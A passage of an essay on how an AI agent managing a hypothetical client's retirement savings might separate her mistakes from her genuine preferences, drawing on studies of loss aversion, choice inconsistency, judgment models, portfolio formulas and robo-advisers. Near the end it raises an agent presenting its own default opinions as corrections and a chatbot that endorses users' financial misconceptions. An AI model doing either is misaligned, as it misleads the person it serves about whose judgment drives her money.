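Her refusal of small bets is even harder to classify. She knows the coin is fair, so the only belief left to check is her prediction of how she would feel. The agent could ask her how she felt a week after a real loss of about that size, but one answer won't prove much.

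Her tobacco rule, by contrast, doesn't rest on a belief about returns, so the agent has nothing to correct under the belief test. She would presumably refuse the shares whether the agent called them "tobacco stocks" or "consumer companies with high dividends that make cigarettes". If the agent showed her that one of her funds held them, she would sell the fund and keep the rule.

### One bet or several

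The wording test gives a surprising result for loss aversion. Suppose a coin flip would win Maria $200 or lose her $100, a slightly better bet than the one she usually refuses. Suppose she counts a gain of *x* dollars as *x* and a loss of *x* dollars as −2.5*x*.

| What she judges | Possible results | Value to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bet | 50% win $200, 50% lose $100 | 100 − 125 = −25 |
| Two bets, judged together | 25% win $400, 50% win $100, 25% lose $200 | 100 + 50 − 125 = +25 |

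She refuses a single bet but accepts two judged together, because a win on one flip offsets a loss on the other before she multiplies the loss by two and a half. At her usual stakes of $150 against $100, however, she needs a package of four before she accepts.

So even if we know exactly how loss-averse Maria is, we can't predict what a copy of her would do without deciding how to group the bets. A copy that considers each flip separately refuses them all, while one that considers them in pairs accepts.

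The economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down a single bet at these stakes but said he would take a hundred of them. The chance of losing money over a hundred flips is about 0.04%. The philosopher Thoma (2022) notes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this pattern of choices is very common, though hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

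In 1995, the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler used the same idea to explain why investors don't hold more shares, even though shares have paid well over the long run. Someone who frequently checks her savings sees many small losses, and if each hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases, shares look like a bad deal. They called this combination of disliking losses and judging results over short periods myopic loss aversion. They estimated that an investor with typical loss aversion who judged her results about once a year would find shares and bonds about equally attractive.

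An AI agent can check prices every minute. If it applied Maria's loss aversion to each minute's price change, it would hardly ever hold shares, because prices fall almost as often as they rise over a minute. It would probably hold many shares if it applied the same loss aversion to the 20 years before she turns 65. A builder who schedules the agent to run every morning may therefore be unknowingly choosing how much of her money is in shares.

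None of this proves that Maria is wrong to refuse a single flip. If her phone reports every result and each loss upsets her, two flips are worth −50 to her, not +25, and she is right to refuse both. If she sees only the total, the value of the package is the better guide. So the agent has to ask whether she would take the package and how she would want to hear the results.

### Whose risks should the agent add up?

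A company that runs agents for many people can also group the agents' choices across customers. This raises what Thoma calls the moral proxy problem, which is whether an artificial agent decides on behalf of its individual user or of a designer or regulator who controls many agents at once.

In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue center can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people in charge of a single rescue would choose to save the one, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who has to decide a hundred such rescues in advance can expect to save 150 people by always gambling, compared with 100 by always playing safe. The chance that gambling saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%, so playing safe looks unreasonable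 for the designer.

Thoma points out that the standard way of building artificial agents, to maximize the expected value of some goal, implicitly adopts the designer's view. She argues that if agents should stand in for their users instead, they need to allow for caution, and could do so through risk settings that users can adjust. Where the designer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, she finds it attractive to use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She admits that a fleet of cautious agents will almost certainly do worse in total.

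Her argument doesn't carry over directly to a broker. Suppose a million customers each took one coin flip to win $200 or lose $100. Together they would gain about $50 million, but around half a million of them would each lose $100, and the others' gains wouldn't compensate them. The rescue center's designer can add up lives because the number of people who survive is what matters. A broker has no similar reason to add up its customers' money, so the favorable total doesn't justify overriding Maria's caution. Grouping Maria's own bets is different because she gets both the wins and the losses.

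Thoma's figures also assume that the results are independent, like coin flips. But agents that hold the same shares all lose money on the same day. Holding shares for longer has some of the same problem, because one long crash can undo years of gains. Assuming independence therefore makes repeated risks look somewhat safer than they are.

### What to conclude from choices that conflict

When the wording of a question changes someone's answer, at least one of the answers must be a poor guide to what is best for them, but it is often unclear which. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it back for. Their median price was $7.12. Other students, who could choose between a mug and various sums of money, valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Both groups faced the same options, since everyone would leave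 with either a mug or cash. The gap arises because people who own a mug think of selling it as a loss, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to handle such conflicts. An observer first sets aside any choices that there is good reason to consider irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as those made when the person misunderstood the options. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available.

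Suppose one student would give both median answers. By this rule, the mug is better for her than $2, because she prefers it whether or not she already owns it. Similarly, $10 is better for her than the mug. But she would turn down $5 for a mug she owned and take $5 over a mug she didn't own, so the rule ranks neither the mug nor $5 above the other.

The same happens with Maria's selling. On a calm evening she chooses to hold through a crash, and during a crash she chooses to sell, so neither is better by the rule unless someone excludes one of the two choices. An adviser who thinks fear clouds her judgment would exclude the choice to sell, and then holding is better. Another might think that calm people forget how awful a crash feels, exclude the choice to hold, and conclude that selling is better. The result depends on which choices count, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves that to the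 person applying it.

The rule could still stop an agent from calling a change an improvement when Maria's own choices conflict over it. But during a crash the agent has to do something with her shares, and "neither is better" doesn't help it decide.

### How people react to their own inconsistencies

When two of a person's choices conflict, asking which one they want to keep leaves the decision to them instead of an adviser. Several experiments have tried this, mostly with lotteries.

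In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six simple rules of consistent choice, such as that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine their choices or to choose for themselves, with real money depending on the decision. About 85% chose the rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with anything they were shown, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as preferring C to A in the example above, and only about 11% accepted those.

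Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Wanting to follow a rule made no measurable difference to whether people followed it. Those who had adopted a rule violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. So Maria's sincere agreement that nobody should sell in a panic would be little evidence that she won't do it.

Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

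| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing two lotteries with the same third one shouldn't change which you prefer | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Prefer a lottery that gives better chances of larger prizes throughout | 29% | 21% | 49% |

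Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes in people's own eyes, but they don't claim that all are. Their control rules are a reason for further caution, because some people evidently adjust to whatever rule they are shown. Among people who had adopted one of these silly opposite rules and then resolved a conflict with it, 36% changed their choices to fit the rule.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data to account for each person making several choices. People were reliably more likely to change their choices to fit the real rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, the two with the highest rates of change in the table. The researchers then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using the rule about picking A. The difference held up, with people correcting on average 21% of their violations of the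 real rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite, but they left most violations unchanged.

People may leave a choice unchanged because they reject the rule or because they don't see how the choice breaks it. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people often miss the conflict when a rule is complicated, which would explain why so many endorsed the rule about larger prizes and then didn't change the choices that broke it. Some participants may also have clicked through because they were tired, since Nielsen and Rehbeck found some signs of fatigue. If Maria changes a choice after a second look, that is fair evidence that the first choice was a mistake. If she doesn't, the agent has learned less and should check that she understood how the choice breaks the rule.

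*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports an experiment closer to Maria's situation. In it, 596 Cornell University students made hypothetical retirement investments. They imagined investing at age 35, and in some cases deciding again at 50, with payoffs in yearly spending from 65 on. The researchers chose these large stakes partly because small gambles mainly measure loss aversion, not the attitude to large risks that matters for a pension. For the same reason, Maria's agent shouldn't base her portfolio on her coin flips.

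The researchers showed each student the same investments in several formats. For example, 25% of students picked one investment when they saw it as a chain of two gambles, but 43% picked it when they saw the overall odds. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense for the answers to differ. Students could then change one answer, both or neither. The researchers also showed students pairs of answers that already agreed, to find out how often people change their answers just because someone asks.

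Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, the share of possible inconsistencies fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end. They revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs they saw, but only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. Some inconsistencies had returned by the start of the second session, though there were still fewer than at first. An agent that gets a considered answer from Maria once should therefore ask again later.

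One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently at 50 depending on whether they had earlier passed up a safe investment. This happened in 13.9% of cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues wondered whether the students were comparing their results with the safe sum they had given up, as a loss-averse person might, but the choices didn't shift in the direction their model of such comparisons predicted. This inconsistency may still be a real preference, although most of the others look like errors.

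The participants were about 21 years old, and no real money depended on their investments. Maria is 45 and has lived through a crash. The study is therefore better evidence that the method works than it is evidence that people like her would revise any particular habit.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

When students in the Cornell study revised an inconsistent answer, the researchers asked them why. In 45.7% of cases, the students said they had made a mistake the first time. In another 38.4%, they said that answering all these questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both answers to mean that the students agreed the two choices should be the same. They include the second answer because it suggests that thinking the questions over helped the students understand their own preferences. But it could also mean that the students formed a new preference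 during the experiment.

Psychologists have found many cases in which people seem to construct a preference when someone asks for it. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. It is hard to believe that the digits merely hid a price these people already had in mind.

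Infante and colleagues think this undermines much of behavioral welfare economics, which tries to measure people's well-being while allowing for their errors. Economists in the field usually work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. According to Infante and colleagues, this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists study the shell in detail but assume that the agent inside exists and has consistent preferences.

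A study of office workers illustrates the difficulty. The workers chose a snack to eat a week later, and those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than those who chose after lunch. The time of day is a poor reason for choosing differently, so something about these choices seems irrational. But removing the influence of hunger doesn't reveal whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice, since a person can reason faultlessly and want either.

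The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of those they criticized, replied that economists can usefully attribute purified preferences to people without believing that people have a rational self hidden inside. In a passage that Benjamin and colleagues quote, he describes a purified preference as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute, of what matters most" to a real person. He concedes that this is little use if nobody can learn about such preferences from what people do. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in turn that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticized.

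Hausman's version suits an agent that can talk to its principal. The agent can propose an account of what matters to Maria, such as "you want to retire comfortably, and you would give up some money to avoid sleepless nights", and she can correct it. It doesn't have to discover what she wanted all along. If she had no settled view, the conversation will help create one. That is not necessarily bad, because people also form their views by talking to friends and advisers, but the agent shouldn't then claim to have only uncovered her preference.

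Infante and colleagues' objection also matters less for Maria's share picking than for her refusal of small bets. Picking shares is like choosing an energy tariff, because more money for the same risk is better by her own account and the agent can measure it. Refusing small bets is more like the mug example, and there may be no correct answer until she gives one.

### Questions that would separate the two readings

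Maria might be selling because of a wrong forecast or because she wants to sleep at night. Her sales look the same either way, but her answers to other questions would probably differ.

| Question | If she misjudges the market | If she sells in order to sleep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where will prices be in a year? | "Lower" | "Probably higher" |
| Should a friend who never worries about money sell too? | "Yes" | "No" |
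| Would you sell if you couldn't see your balance for a year? | "Yes, if I heard that the market had crashed" | "Probably not" |
| If prices recovered a month after you sold, would you regret it? | "Yes" | "Not much" |
| Now that you know what your last sale cost you, would you do it again? | "No" | "Yes" |

The question about the friend is particularly useful because a price forecast would apply to the friend's shares too, while Maria's sleep is her own concern. In a third possible pattern, Maria expects prices to recover, tells her friend to hold, and bitterly regrets her own sale. She sold because she lost her nerve, and would probably welcome help with that, since she neither misjudged the market nor thinks a quiet night was worth what the sale cost her.

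Maria's answers are also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them. A woman who wanted to be poor could answer every question as if she wanted to be rich. The agent can use Maria's answers to choose between the readings only if it assumes that she mostly means what she says and has some insight into her own reasons. It also has to decide how much weight to give a calm answer compared with a frightened one. These are normative assumptions, and no amount of data will supply them. The builder should write them down and show them to Maria, who may disagree.

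The agent should ask Maria before a crash, when she has time to think, and again during the next sharp fall to see whether her answers change. It should vary the order of the questions. It should also ask what she expects before telling her what happened after past falls, or it won't find out whether her forecast was wrong.

Maria's answers may well reveal both a mistake and a preference. Suppose she expects prices to be lower in a year, would tell her friend to sell, and gives up the forecast once she has seen how earlier falls ended. Her selling rested at least partly on a mistake. If she then adds that she would still want to sell something because she lay awake for weeks last time, the agent can correct her forecast, but any plan it proposes also has to let her sleep.

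## Correcting mistakes while keeping the person's aims

When Maria's agent has good reason to call one of her habits a mistake, it should use the mildest method that corrects it, because stronger ones leave less of the decision to her. The mildest is to apply her own rules more consistently than she does. If the habit rests on a false belief, the agent can correct the belief and work out what she would then choose. If she knows better but slips anyway, the agent can change how often she sees her results or how quickly she can act on them.

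### Applying her own rules more consistently

Suppose Maria rates companies out of ten by looking at their profits, debts and recent share prices. On Monday she gives one company a seven, and on Friday, when she is tired, she gives another with identical figures a five. An agent can remove this kind of error without having any opinion about companies. It asks her to rate a hundred of them, finds the weights on the three facts that best reproduce her ratings, and uses those weights to rate new companies. Psychologists call this bootstrapping because it uses a judge's own judgments to improve on them.

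*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* traces the idea to Paul Meehl, who asked in the 1950s whether clinical psychologists judged patients more accurately than an equation did. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He built a formula from each clinician's judgments. On average, the formulas matched the actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians they imitated did, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.28.

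The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains how this can happen. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes the model as a symmetry between the environment and the person. On one side, facts such as profits and debts predict how a company will do. On the other side, the same facts predict what the judge will say about it. The lens-model equation combines the two sides:

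accuracy = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. *Rₑ*, the predictability of the outcome, is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts it. *Rₛ*, the judge's consistency, is how well a weighted sum of the facts reproduces her ratings. *G* is how closely those two weighted sums match. *C* stands for unmodeled knowledge. For example, Maria may have heard that a company's accounts are unreliable, which could make her ratings more accurate in a way the three facts can't explain.

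Suppose the match is 0.9, the predictability 0.8 and Maria's consistency 0.7, and she has no unmodeled knowledge. Her accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The formula always gives the same rating to the same facts, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. She could still beat the formula if she knew something useful that it leaves out, but with these numbers her *C* would have to be above 0.50.

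A later meta-analysis of 249 judgment tasks from 86 papers, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008), found that people's judgments were fairly accurate on average, so the formulas were being compared with judgment that was already better than guesswork. Another meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), found that models of judges did better than the judges overall. The advantage was larger when researchers checked judgments against an objective outcome than when they used a subjective standard or a test score. An agent should therefore expect more from bootstrapping when Maria is forecasting something than when she is deciding what she likes.

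In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found that formulas with random weights predicted outcomes about as well as formulas modeled on judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. Most of the gain seems to come from consistency alone, so the formula's success doesn't show that the judge's weights were good.

| | Match | Predictability | Maria's accuracy | Formula's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
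| Good rule, predictable outcome | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Good rule, outcome hard to predict | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Poor rule | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Rule that points the wrong way | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.28 | −0.40 |

(Maria's consistency is 0.7 throughout, and she has no unmodeled knowledge.)

The formula keeps any systematic bias in Maria's ratings, because its weights come from those ratings. If she gives too much weight to last year's price rise, so does the formula, and it has the same low match as she does. If her rule tends to rate worse shares higher, applying it consistently makes the results worse, because her lapses at least diluted the error. Averaging her ratings with those of other clients wouldn't help if most of them make the same mistake. The equation also doesn't measure errors of level. Maria could expect every share to return ten percentage points more than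 it will and still rank them all correctly, and a formula built from her forecasts would overestimate returns by the same amount.

Share picking probably belongs in the second row of the table, because public facts about companies are little help in predicting which shares will beat the market. Bootstrapping would help Maria more where her rule is sound but she applies it inconsistently. For example, she might believe in saving half of every bonus, but save most of one and none of the next. An agent that saved half each time would be applying her own rule without the lapses.

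### Correcting a belief and leaving the taste alone

How much of her savings Maria puts into shares depends on what she expects them to earn and on how much she minds risk. Her expectation can be wrong, while her dislike of risk is a taste. A standard formula in finance, which Robert Merton derived in 1969, keeps the two apart:

share of savings in stocks = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

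The excess return is what stocks earn beyond what a safe investment earns. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how widely returns swing from year to year. Risk aversion is a number that is higher for more cautious people.

Suppose Maria's risk aversion is 4 and the volatility of stocks is 18%, so the variance is 0.0324. She believes that stocks will earn 10% a year more than safe investments. Dividing 0.10 by 4 × 0.0324 gives 77% in stocks. If the evidence supports an excess return of only 4.5%, the same calculation gives 35%. The agent has more than halved her stockholding without changing her risk aversion. By the formula, a person with her risk aversion would choose 35% if she had the better estimate.

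| | Expected excess return | Volatility | Risk aversion | Share in stocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria's own belief | 10% | 18% | 4 | 77% |
| Corrected belief | 4.5% | 18% | 4 | 35% |
| Right about the return, too sure of it | 4.5% | 12% | 4 | 78% |
| Belief mistaken for a taste | 4.5% | 18% | 1.8 | 77% |

The third row shows another form of overconfidence. Maria could be right about the average return but underestimate how far the results might stray from it. If she thinks volatility is 12%, she puts 78% in stocks, almost the same share as if she expected an average return of 10%. The agent therefore has to ask her for a range of outcomes as well as a best guess.

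In the last row, an agent sees that Maria holds 77% in stocks and assumes she expects the same 4.5% as everyone else. It concludes she must enjoy risk and sets her risk aversion at 1.8. It then keeps her at 77% to respect her tastes, so her error becomes a permanent part of her profile. To avoid this, the agent can ask what she expects stocks to earn and measure her attitude to risk separately, using choices whose odds she knows.

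Correcting the belief also changes what Maria can plan for. Suppose safe investments pay 2.5% a year. With 77% in stocks and a 10% excess return, she expects about 10.2% a year, which would turn her $200,000 into roughly $1.4 million at 65. With the corrected belief and 35% in stocks, she can expect about 4.1% a year and roughly $440,000. That is less than the $500,000 she needs, and she still chooses how to make up the difference.

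The smaller holding may also make her less likely to panic. If stocks fell by a fifth, she would lose about $31,000 with 77% in stocks, but $14,000 with 35%.

The formula assumes one kind of stock investment and one safe one, and it leaves out Maria's future wages and any special dislike of losses. Its result is also very sensitive to the agent's estimate of the excess return. An estimate of 3% gives 23% in stocks, while 6% gives 46%. A careful agent would show Maria that range, and would also apply the formula to clients whose tastes seem odd. A client with a risk aversion of 10 would hold only 14% in stocks on the corrected belief, and the agent shouldn't raise that just because most people hold more.

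### Whether a conversation can correct a belief

An agent could use the better estimate without telling Maria, but then she would not understand why her portfolio had changed. It would be better if she came to believe the estimate herself. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, tested whether talking to a language model can change people's beliefs in this way.

In three preregistered studies, employed American adults rated their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions on a scale from −100 to 100, without being told that the statements were wrong. The list included errors about predicting markets, spreading risk and the costs of financial products. Each participant explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing. Some then discussed it with a chatbot built on the older model GPT-4o, whose instructions included finance professors' explanations.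 Afterwards, the participants rated the statement again.

Any chat might soften a strong opinion, so the participants in the first study also discussed a statement with no objectively correct answer. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with this neutral statement. Most participants ended up near zero, meaning they were unsure of the misconception but didn't reject it. The change lasted at least ten days among those who came back. Maria might similarly go from being certain she can beat the market to doubting it, which may or may not be enough to stop her trading.

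In the second study, participants talked to a chatbot told to correct the misconception, talked to a chatbot told only to discuss it, wrote down their own reasons, or did an unrelated task. The correcting chatbot lowered agreement with the misconception by about 49 points more than the unrelated task did. The discussing chatbot made no measurable difference on average, but it strengthened some people's belief in the misconception. After talking to it, 27.6% of participants had moved at least five points further toward the misconception, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task.

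Ross and colleagues suggest that people may take a belief to be reasonable if someone discusses it without objecting. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o whether it agreed with the statements, it also agreed, on average, with several of the misconceptions. A newer model might object more often unprompted, but a builder shouldn't assume so without testing it.

The level of the chatbot's arguments also mattered. In the third study, participants whose chatbot matched its arguments to their financial knowledge corrected their views by 54 points on average. Those who got simpler arguments moved 29 points less and found the chatbot less competent. More advanced arguments worked about as well as matched ones. Maria considers herself an experienced investor, so a beginner's lecture on diversification might well fail to persuade her.

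These effects are probably somewhat overestimated. In the second study, the researchers excluded people who hadn't sent enough relevant messages, but only from the group with the correcting chatbot. They kept 76% of that group and at least 95% of the others, so the rule removed the least engaged people from only one side of the comparison. In the third study, they kept just 44% of the group with matched arguments. In the second study, only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns, so part of its advantage may also come from the length of the exchange.

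The studies also measured what people said they believed, not what they did with their money. Someone can agree that frequent trading loses money and still trade frequently. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that endorsing a rule of choice made no measurable difference to whether people followed it. If Maria keeps trading after her belief has changed, the agent needs something other than better arguments.

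### What frequent trading costs

The best-known study of frequent trading, Barber and Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), examined 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. Over this period, the market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. The average household replaced about three-quarters of its portfolio each year. Barber and Odean argue that overconfidence can explain both the heavy trading and the poor results.

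Trading has become much cheaper since the 1990s, so Maria would probably lose less to commissions than those households did. But she still pays the gap between buying and selling prices, may owe tax on her gains, and can still choose bad investments. If trading cost her 1.5 percentage points a year, the amount by which the average household trailed the market, her savings would grow at 3.5% a year instead of 5%. She would then have about $398,000 at 65 instead of $531,000, and the difference of $133,000 is two-thirds of what she has now. If she trailed the market by 6.5 points a year, as the most active households did, she would reach 65 with less than she started with.

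### Changing what she sees and how fast she can act

Benartzi and Thaler's work on myopic loss aversion suggests that Maria would panic less if she checked her account less often. Suppose she holds only stocks, which return 7% a year on average with a volatility of 18%. If returns follow a bell curve, each look has about a 35% chance of showing a loss if she checks yearly, 45% if monthly and 49% if daily. Over 20 years, she would see about 7 losses by checking yearly, 109 by checking monthly and almost 2,500 by checking daily.

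Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters found in a 1997 experiment that people bet more on a favorable gamble when they saw the results less often. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. In 2017, John Beshears and colleagues made the setting more like real investing and found that showing people returns less often or in more combined form did not change how much they put into stocks. An agent could send Maria a yearly report by default, provided she can look whenever she likes. It should still tell her promptly about anything that calls for a decision, such as a change in her tax position.

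A delay interferes more, because it stops her from doing something she wants to do now. Maria could agree on a calm evening that any order to sell more than a tenth of her savings will wait until the next day. Without that agreement, the agent would have to follow a lawful order to sell immediately. Waiting is usually cheap. At 18% volatility, stocks typically move by about 1.1% in a day, so delaying the sale of $70,000 in stocks would gain or lose her around $800. In a crash, the gain or loss could be several times as large. A delay helps only if her fear passes within a day, and some crashes last for months.

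Automatic rebalancing goes further, because the agent trades without waiting for her. Suppose Maria's target is 35% in stocks, so she has $70,000 in stocks and $130,000 in safe investments. If stocks fall by 30%, hers are worth $49,000 and make up 27% of her savings. To get back to 35%, the agent buys about $13,700 of stocks. It buys when she most wants to sell, so she has to understand beforehand that rebalancing works this way.

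*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studies a milder version, in which software recommends trades and people decide whether to make them. Amundi, a large French asset manager where Brière works, introduced the service in employee savings plans in 2017. The software proposes a mix of the funds the employer offers, then emails the employee whenever their portfolio drifts too far from the target.

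People who signed up raised their share of stocks by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average share of 22%. Their returns after fees rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year, and roughly half of that increase came from how they rebalanced. When the software emailed someone, the gap between their actual and target share of stocks averaged 6.2 percentage points, and the email reduced it by 4.6 points. Bianchi and Brière attribute the extra return to users' changing exposure to well-known sources of investment risk, which tend to pay more on average because they can also perform badly.

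They then calculated that the users would have earned only about 0.025 percentage points more a year if the software had rebalanced for them. On Maria's $200,000, that would be $50 a year, so she would lose little by keeping the final decision.

That is only an average, though, and users were significantly less likely to follow the recommendations when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020, the kind of periods that matter most for someone like Maria. They also held modest amounts in stocks, so ignoring an email couldn't cost them much, whereas Maria's panic sale in the earlier example cost her more than $100,000 by age 65. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to ask her before ordinary rebalancing, and to rebalance automatically during a sharp fall only if she has chosen that in advance.

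### Whether automated advice reduces biases

Other researchers have measured whether investors' habits change when they use a robo-adviser. Several look at the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value more readily than those that have lost it. Maria's habit of selling after the whole market falls is different. Researchers measure the disposition effect as the proportion of gains an investor realizes by selling minus the proportion of losses.

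D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied 11,265 clients of an Indian broker who used its portfolio optimizer. The tool calculates a better mix of the client's own stocks and up to 15 others, and the client can make all the trades with one click. Before using it, clients were about 2 percentage points more likely to sell a stock at a gain than at a loss. Afterwards, the difference was about 30% smaller. Their tendency to sell their best performers fell by about a quarter, but their tendency to buy stocks that had just risen fell by only about 1%.

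Part of this may be mechanical. The tool's own trades have none of these biases, so clients who click on them will look less biased even if they have learned nothing. That is fine if an agent keeps managing the account, but it wouldn't help Maria if she later took over again.

The financial benefits depended on how the clients had invested before. Those with only one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned more. Those who already held more than ten stocks paid more in trading fees, but their average returns didn't improve. If Maria owns stock in 20 companies and loves to trade, a tool like this could give her what seems like a good reason to trade even more. An agent acting for her should therefore consider what its recommendations would cost her before making them.

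Checking the account more often seems to be a common side effect. The Indian clients logged in on about one more day a month, and the French savers' visits rose from about 1.0 to 1.3 a month. So advice that improves someone's portfolio can also give them more chances to worry about it.

In *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, Back, Morana and Spann (2023) tested the disposition effect in a laboratory, where they could randomly assign who got advice. They gave 195 people, mostly students, play money to trade six assets over ten rounds, and paid them according to their results. Some assets were more likely to rise than others, but participants didn't know which. The best strategy was to buy whichever asset had the highest price, and the robo-adviser recommended this to anyone who asked.

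The disposition effect was 0.06 without the adviser and −0.07 with it, mainly because people with advice were more willing to sell at a loss. The best strategy would have produced −0.45 on average, so the advice moved participants only about a quarter of the way toward it. One reason is that people had to ask for the advice, and 20 of the 96 with access to it never did.

In a second experiment, with 407 people, Back and colleagues gave some participants an adviser called Charles, with a picture and a chat window, and gave others the same advice through a plain button. Participants with Charles asked for advice 3.1 times on average, while those with the button pressed it 5.5 times. When both versions gave advice automatically every round, the design made no difference to the disposition effect. A builder who wants Maria to use her agent's corrections should make them easy to get, and shouldn't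 assume that a humanlike design will help.

### People who choose advice may already be changing

Outside the laboratory, investors decide for themselves whether to use a robo-adviser. In the French plans, employers offered the service to 646,884 people, and about 2% of them (14,635) had signed up by November 2018. At the Indian broker, clients who used the robo-adviser had logged in more, traded more and held more money than those who didn't.

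Comparing the same people before and after they sign up for a robo-adviser controls for traits that stay constant, such as education, but not for changes that happen at the same time as signing up. For example, someone who resolves on New Year's Day to stop gambling on single stocks might sign up that week. Their portfolio would have improved anyway, but the improvement would look like the robo-adviser's effect.

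D'Acunto and colleagues tried to address this problem with telephone records. On some days, the broker's staff called clients to promote the tool, and the researchers compared clients who used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up. The biases still declined more among the users, but the reduction in portfolio risk disappeared. The comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because the users had still agreed to try the tool, and the researchers left out clients who answered and declined.

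The French researchers compared people who signed up with people who had completed the first steps but not subscribed, since both groups had shown interest. The choice of comparison group seems to matter a great deal. Their earlier paper, *Robo-Advising for Small Investors* (2021), mainly used employees whose companies didn't offer the service, and covered a shorter period. It put the gain in returns at 5.4 percentage points a year, about twice the later estimate, and the increase in the share of stocks at 8.6 points, compared with 3 in the later paper.

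In *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied 11,145 clients who joined a German bank's robo-adviser between 2014 and 2017, including 4,488 whose earlier accounts the researchers could examine. The bank had advertised the service to randomly chosen clients at different times. Clients who joined within 30 days of hearing from the bank were less likely to have chosen that moment because of a change in their lives, and their portfolios changed at least as much as those of people who joined later. The researchers consider this limited evidence that the robo-adviser caused the changes, and don't claim to have ruled out other explanations.

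The changes were large. The share of index funds rose by 20.6 percentage points, and the share of German companies and funds in clients' stock investments fell by 10.1 points. Clients also spread their money more widely. They traded more, and the whole increase came from buying. The savings they still managed themselves also became somewhat better diversified, which suggests that some clients had learned from the advice.

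Most clients would presumably welcome lower fees and better diversification if someone explained them. It is harder to say whether the German clients wanted more of their money in risky assets, a share that rose by 9.5 percentage points from an average of 44.6%. Some may have been avoiding stocks because they underestimated the returns, in which case the robo-adviser corrected a mistaken belief. Others may simply have disliked risk and gone along with the recommendation. Clients gave the software their acceptable risk, the amount, the timing of deposits and their investment horizon, but not the returns they expected from stocks, so it couldn't have distinguished the two groups. Maria, who expects too much from stocks, would have needed the opposite correction.

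## Checking that the improvement is not the agent's own opinion

Suppose Maria has 77% of her savings in stocks and her agent reduces that to 60%. The agent may have corrected her forecast of returns, or it may recommend about 60% to almost any 45-year-old and call the change a correction. Maria can't tell from the result which happened, and the agent's explanation may sound equally good either way.

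Any agent allowed to improve on someone's judgment can go wrong like this, even if nobody intends it. Human advisers bring their own opinions about investing to every client. A language model has a default, which is the answer it gives when told nothing about the person. If the agent's departures from Maria's choices mostly match that default, she may just be getting the model's opinions presented as improvements on her judgment.

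### Human advisers and their own opinions

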